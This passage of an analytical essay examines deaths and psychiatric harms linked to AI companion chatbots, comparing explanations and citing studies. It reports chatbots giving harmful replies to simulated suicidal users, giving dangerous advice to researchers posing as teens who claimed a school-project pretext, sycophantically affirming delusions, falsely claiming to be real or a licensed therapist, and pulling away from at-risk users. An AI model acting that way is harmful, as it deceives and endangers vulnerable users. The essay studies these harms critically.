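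If the facts alleged in even one of the suits are true, this kind of harm can occur without an invented character. Fiction could still have contributed to Sewell's death, just as alcohol can cause crashes even though sober drivers crash too. A user who asks ChatGPT about Stoicism has no reason to think the answer belongs to a story, so there is no fictional frame to misunderstand, even if ChatGPT's helpful manner is itself a character, as Shanahan and his co-authors suggest.

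A pretext can also change a chatbot's answers when no fictional character is involved. Fortune describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against dangerous behaviour, but gave detailed advice on it when they claimed it was for a presentation or school project.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment comparing characters with plain assistants. A language model played six invented people in suicidal crisis, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, and held 960 conversations of 20 turns with chatbots in the form the public uses. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, marked each reply for harmful behaviour, from standing in for professional care to helping with a suicide plan. The table gives the share of conversations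 with at least five such marks.

| Chatbot | Presented as | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | A character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | A character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | A character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | An assistant | 82.5% |
| Replika | A companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | An assistant | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | An assistant | 16.7% |
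| Claude Sonnet 5 | An assistant | 10.0% |

Grok, with no character, did about as badly as the companion apps, which supports the view that fiction is unnecessary for harm. The three Character.AI personas, which shared a model and an app, also differed little from one another. If the story caused the harm, one would expect the bully to do clearly worse than the therapist, but it did slightly better.

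As a group, the companion apps were still much worse than the other three assistants, so a company's choices matter a lot. Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the system prompts, the training or the product design was responsible. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but a single model applied them, and the company that made it also makes one of the better-scoring chatbots. The simulated users mixed Singapore's languages and slang, which may have confused some systems more than others.

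Grok showed some sign of recognising the risk in 85% of conversations but still produced harmful replies. The results suggest a worse problem than failing to understand what the user means.

Chatbots can fail users by withdrawing as well as by agreeing with them. Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of suicidal risk. They warn that such withdrawal may leave people feeling dismissed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking help. A model that stopped replying to Sewell might have hurt him in another way.

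Sycophancy fits Pierre's published messages better than a failed fiction does, since nobody seems to have started a story. It is also compatible with the explanation from vulnerability. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interact with a model's tendency to agree and to invent things, and that this contributes to delusions. They call the mechanism provisional. It would explain why Pierre's conversation about the climate turned mystical when most people's conversations with chatbots on that subject do not. It does not explain one of the worst published lines, in which Eliza brought up his death herself.

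The chatbot's tendency to agree with the user explains why its replies to Sewell changed with his wording, but not why it demanded, unprompted, that he avoid other women. This explanation fits Bue's case worst of the three, because the chatbot pressed on when he asked to slow down.

### A false statement and no story

Calling Bue's case a failed fiction may be too kind to Meta, because he never agreed to a story. Without that agreement, the chatbot's "I'm REAL" and the New York address it gave him were false statements that he relied on, and calling the chatbot a character only makes them sound milder.

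Meta could reply that it was offering a character, as its launch campaign and the "AI" label showed, and that it had nothing to gain from sending a man to an address in Manhattan. In Searle's terms, the company was pretending as people do in charades, without intending to deceive. Deception normally requires that intention, and no employee wrote the message with the address.

This is a fair answer to an accusation of fraud but a poor one to the complaint that Meta misled him, because people can mislead others without meaning to. A bus company that leaves last year's timetable at a stop hasn't lied to anyone, but it is responsible when passengers miss their buses. If Meta thought it was running a game, it also had more reason than a fraudster to make sure that a player who asked could find out that it was a game.

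The two accounts are partly compatible. The persona explains why the software wrote as a woman who blushed and had a front door, since the model was continuing the part it had been given. But Bue had only the messages, and those claims were false. Falsehood explains his death better than the persona does, provided this doesn't imply that anyone plotted to deceive him.

The objection is much weaker in the other two cases, because Pierre and Sewell both apparently knew they were writing to software. The therapist character's false claim to be licensed was a deception by any ordinary standard, but no published evidence links it to Sewell's death.

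A chatbot can also make false claims about real people. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and strange behaviour. Her phone contained thousands of messages with a chatbot, including false information that somebody she liked returned her feelings. The chatbot had no basis for this claim, just as Eliza had no basis for its claim about whom Pierre loved more. The doctors also looked for physical causes, because the girl had a cold and a slight fever, and the case does not establish that the chatbot made her ill.

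### Attachment without a false belief

Sewell could have known that Dany was invented, loved her anyway, and been harmed by that, so his case can be explained without any false belief. Readers grieve for characters in novels, but a novel ends and does not reply, whereas Dany was available at any hour for ten months.

Most of what Sewell's family noticed fits this account. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on mental health and chatbots, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention to the chatbot as harms that can occur even when no message is overtly unsafe. Sewell showed signs of each during his months on the app. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) summarises research on Replika users that found strong attachments, and distress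 when the software behaved unpredictably or did not return the intimacy users thought they had.

Attachment could also explain why five days without a phone might have hurt Sewell badly, whether or not he thought the character existed. He had lost contact with her after writing to her almost daily, and his parents could not have known that taking the phone would end a relationship as well as remove a distraction.

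Attachment alone explains the journal less well, since a boy who merely missed a favourite character would have had no reason to write about shifting. His attachment explains the ten months better than any mistake about Dany does, but in his last days he seems at least to have hoped he could reach her world. The attachment and the hope probably worked together, since he had little reason to want to reach that world except that she was in it.

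Pierre may also have been dependent on the chatbot. La Libre described the conversations as a drug he turned to morning and night, and the replies about love and paradise would have strengthened his attachment. But the hopes he expressed were for the planet. Dependence is an unlikely explanation for Bue's death because his correspondence with Billie was short.

If attachment alone can do harm, limiting how long children use chatbots, or the romantic content they see, would prevent more of that harm than truthful answers or notices would. But many adults are fond of chatbots without coming to harm, so the argument does not support such limits for everyone.

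### How common any of this is

Many people now use chatbots for companionship. Liao and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American adolescents had used AI companions, and a Singapore study in which one in ten residents turned to chatbots for companionship. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports a December 2025 Pew survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots of any kind daily. Aquilina cites a national survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, a quarter of whom had used chatbots for mental health support.

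These surveys measure use, and may include people who tried a companion only once. There seems to be no published figure for how often users come to believe that a persona or its promises are real. The article on trajectories says only that "a minority" drift towards delusion or crisis.

Clinical evidence comes mostly from single cases. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with a drug-induced manic episode, whose delusions a chatbot appeared to confirm while contradicting medical advice. They had some of his messages, which is rare, and they note that most earlier accounts of this problem came from the news media.

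Chung and colleagues examined 71 news articles on 36 cases in which journalists linked a psychiatric crisis to a chatbot, and found that such coverage can establish little. Only four articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation. Chat logs or screenshots were the usual evidence, and just one article relied mainly on police or medical records. Of the 45 articles the reviewers could classify for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Families who sue have lawyers, documents and a reason to speak, so their cases are more likely to reach the public.

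Their search covered articles from November 2022 onwards, but the earliest one they included dates from September 2025. Newspapers had reported the deaths of Pierre, Sewell and Bue before then, so the most systematic survey of such reports omits the first accounts of all three.

A handful of cases is weak evidence about risk. Favril and colleagues estimate that over 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, roughly 1,750 people in a group the size of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Character.AI's users are younger than the world's population, so the real number could be quite different, but some people who use companion apps will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to the apps. A larger number may be harmed without anyone checking their phones for evidence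 of it.

Three publicised deaths cannot show how often such harm occurs or whether companion apps raise or lower the risk for most of their users. They also cannot show whether men are in more danger than women, although all three users were male, or whether invented characters are more dangerous than plain assistants. To compare the two kinds of chatbot, researchers would have to follow similar people using each and read the conversations of those who came to no harm. Only the companies now hold many of those conversations.
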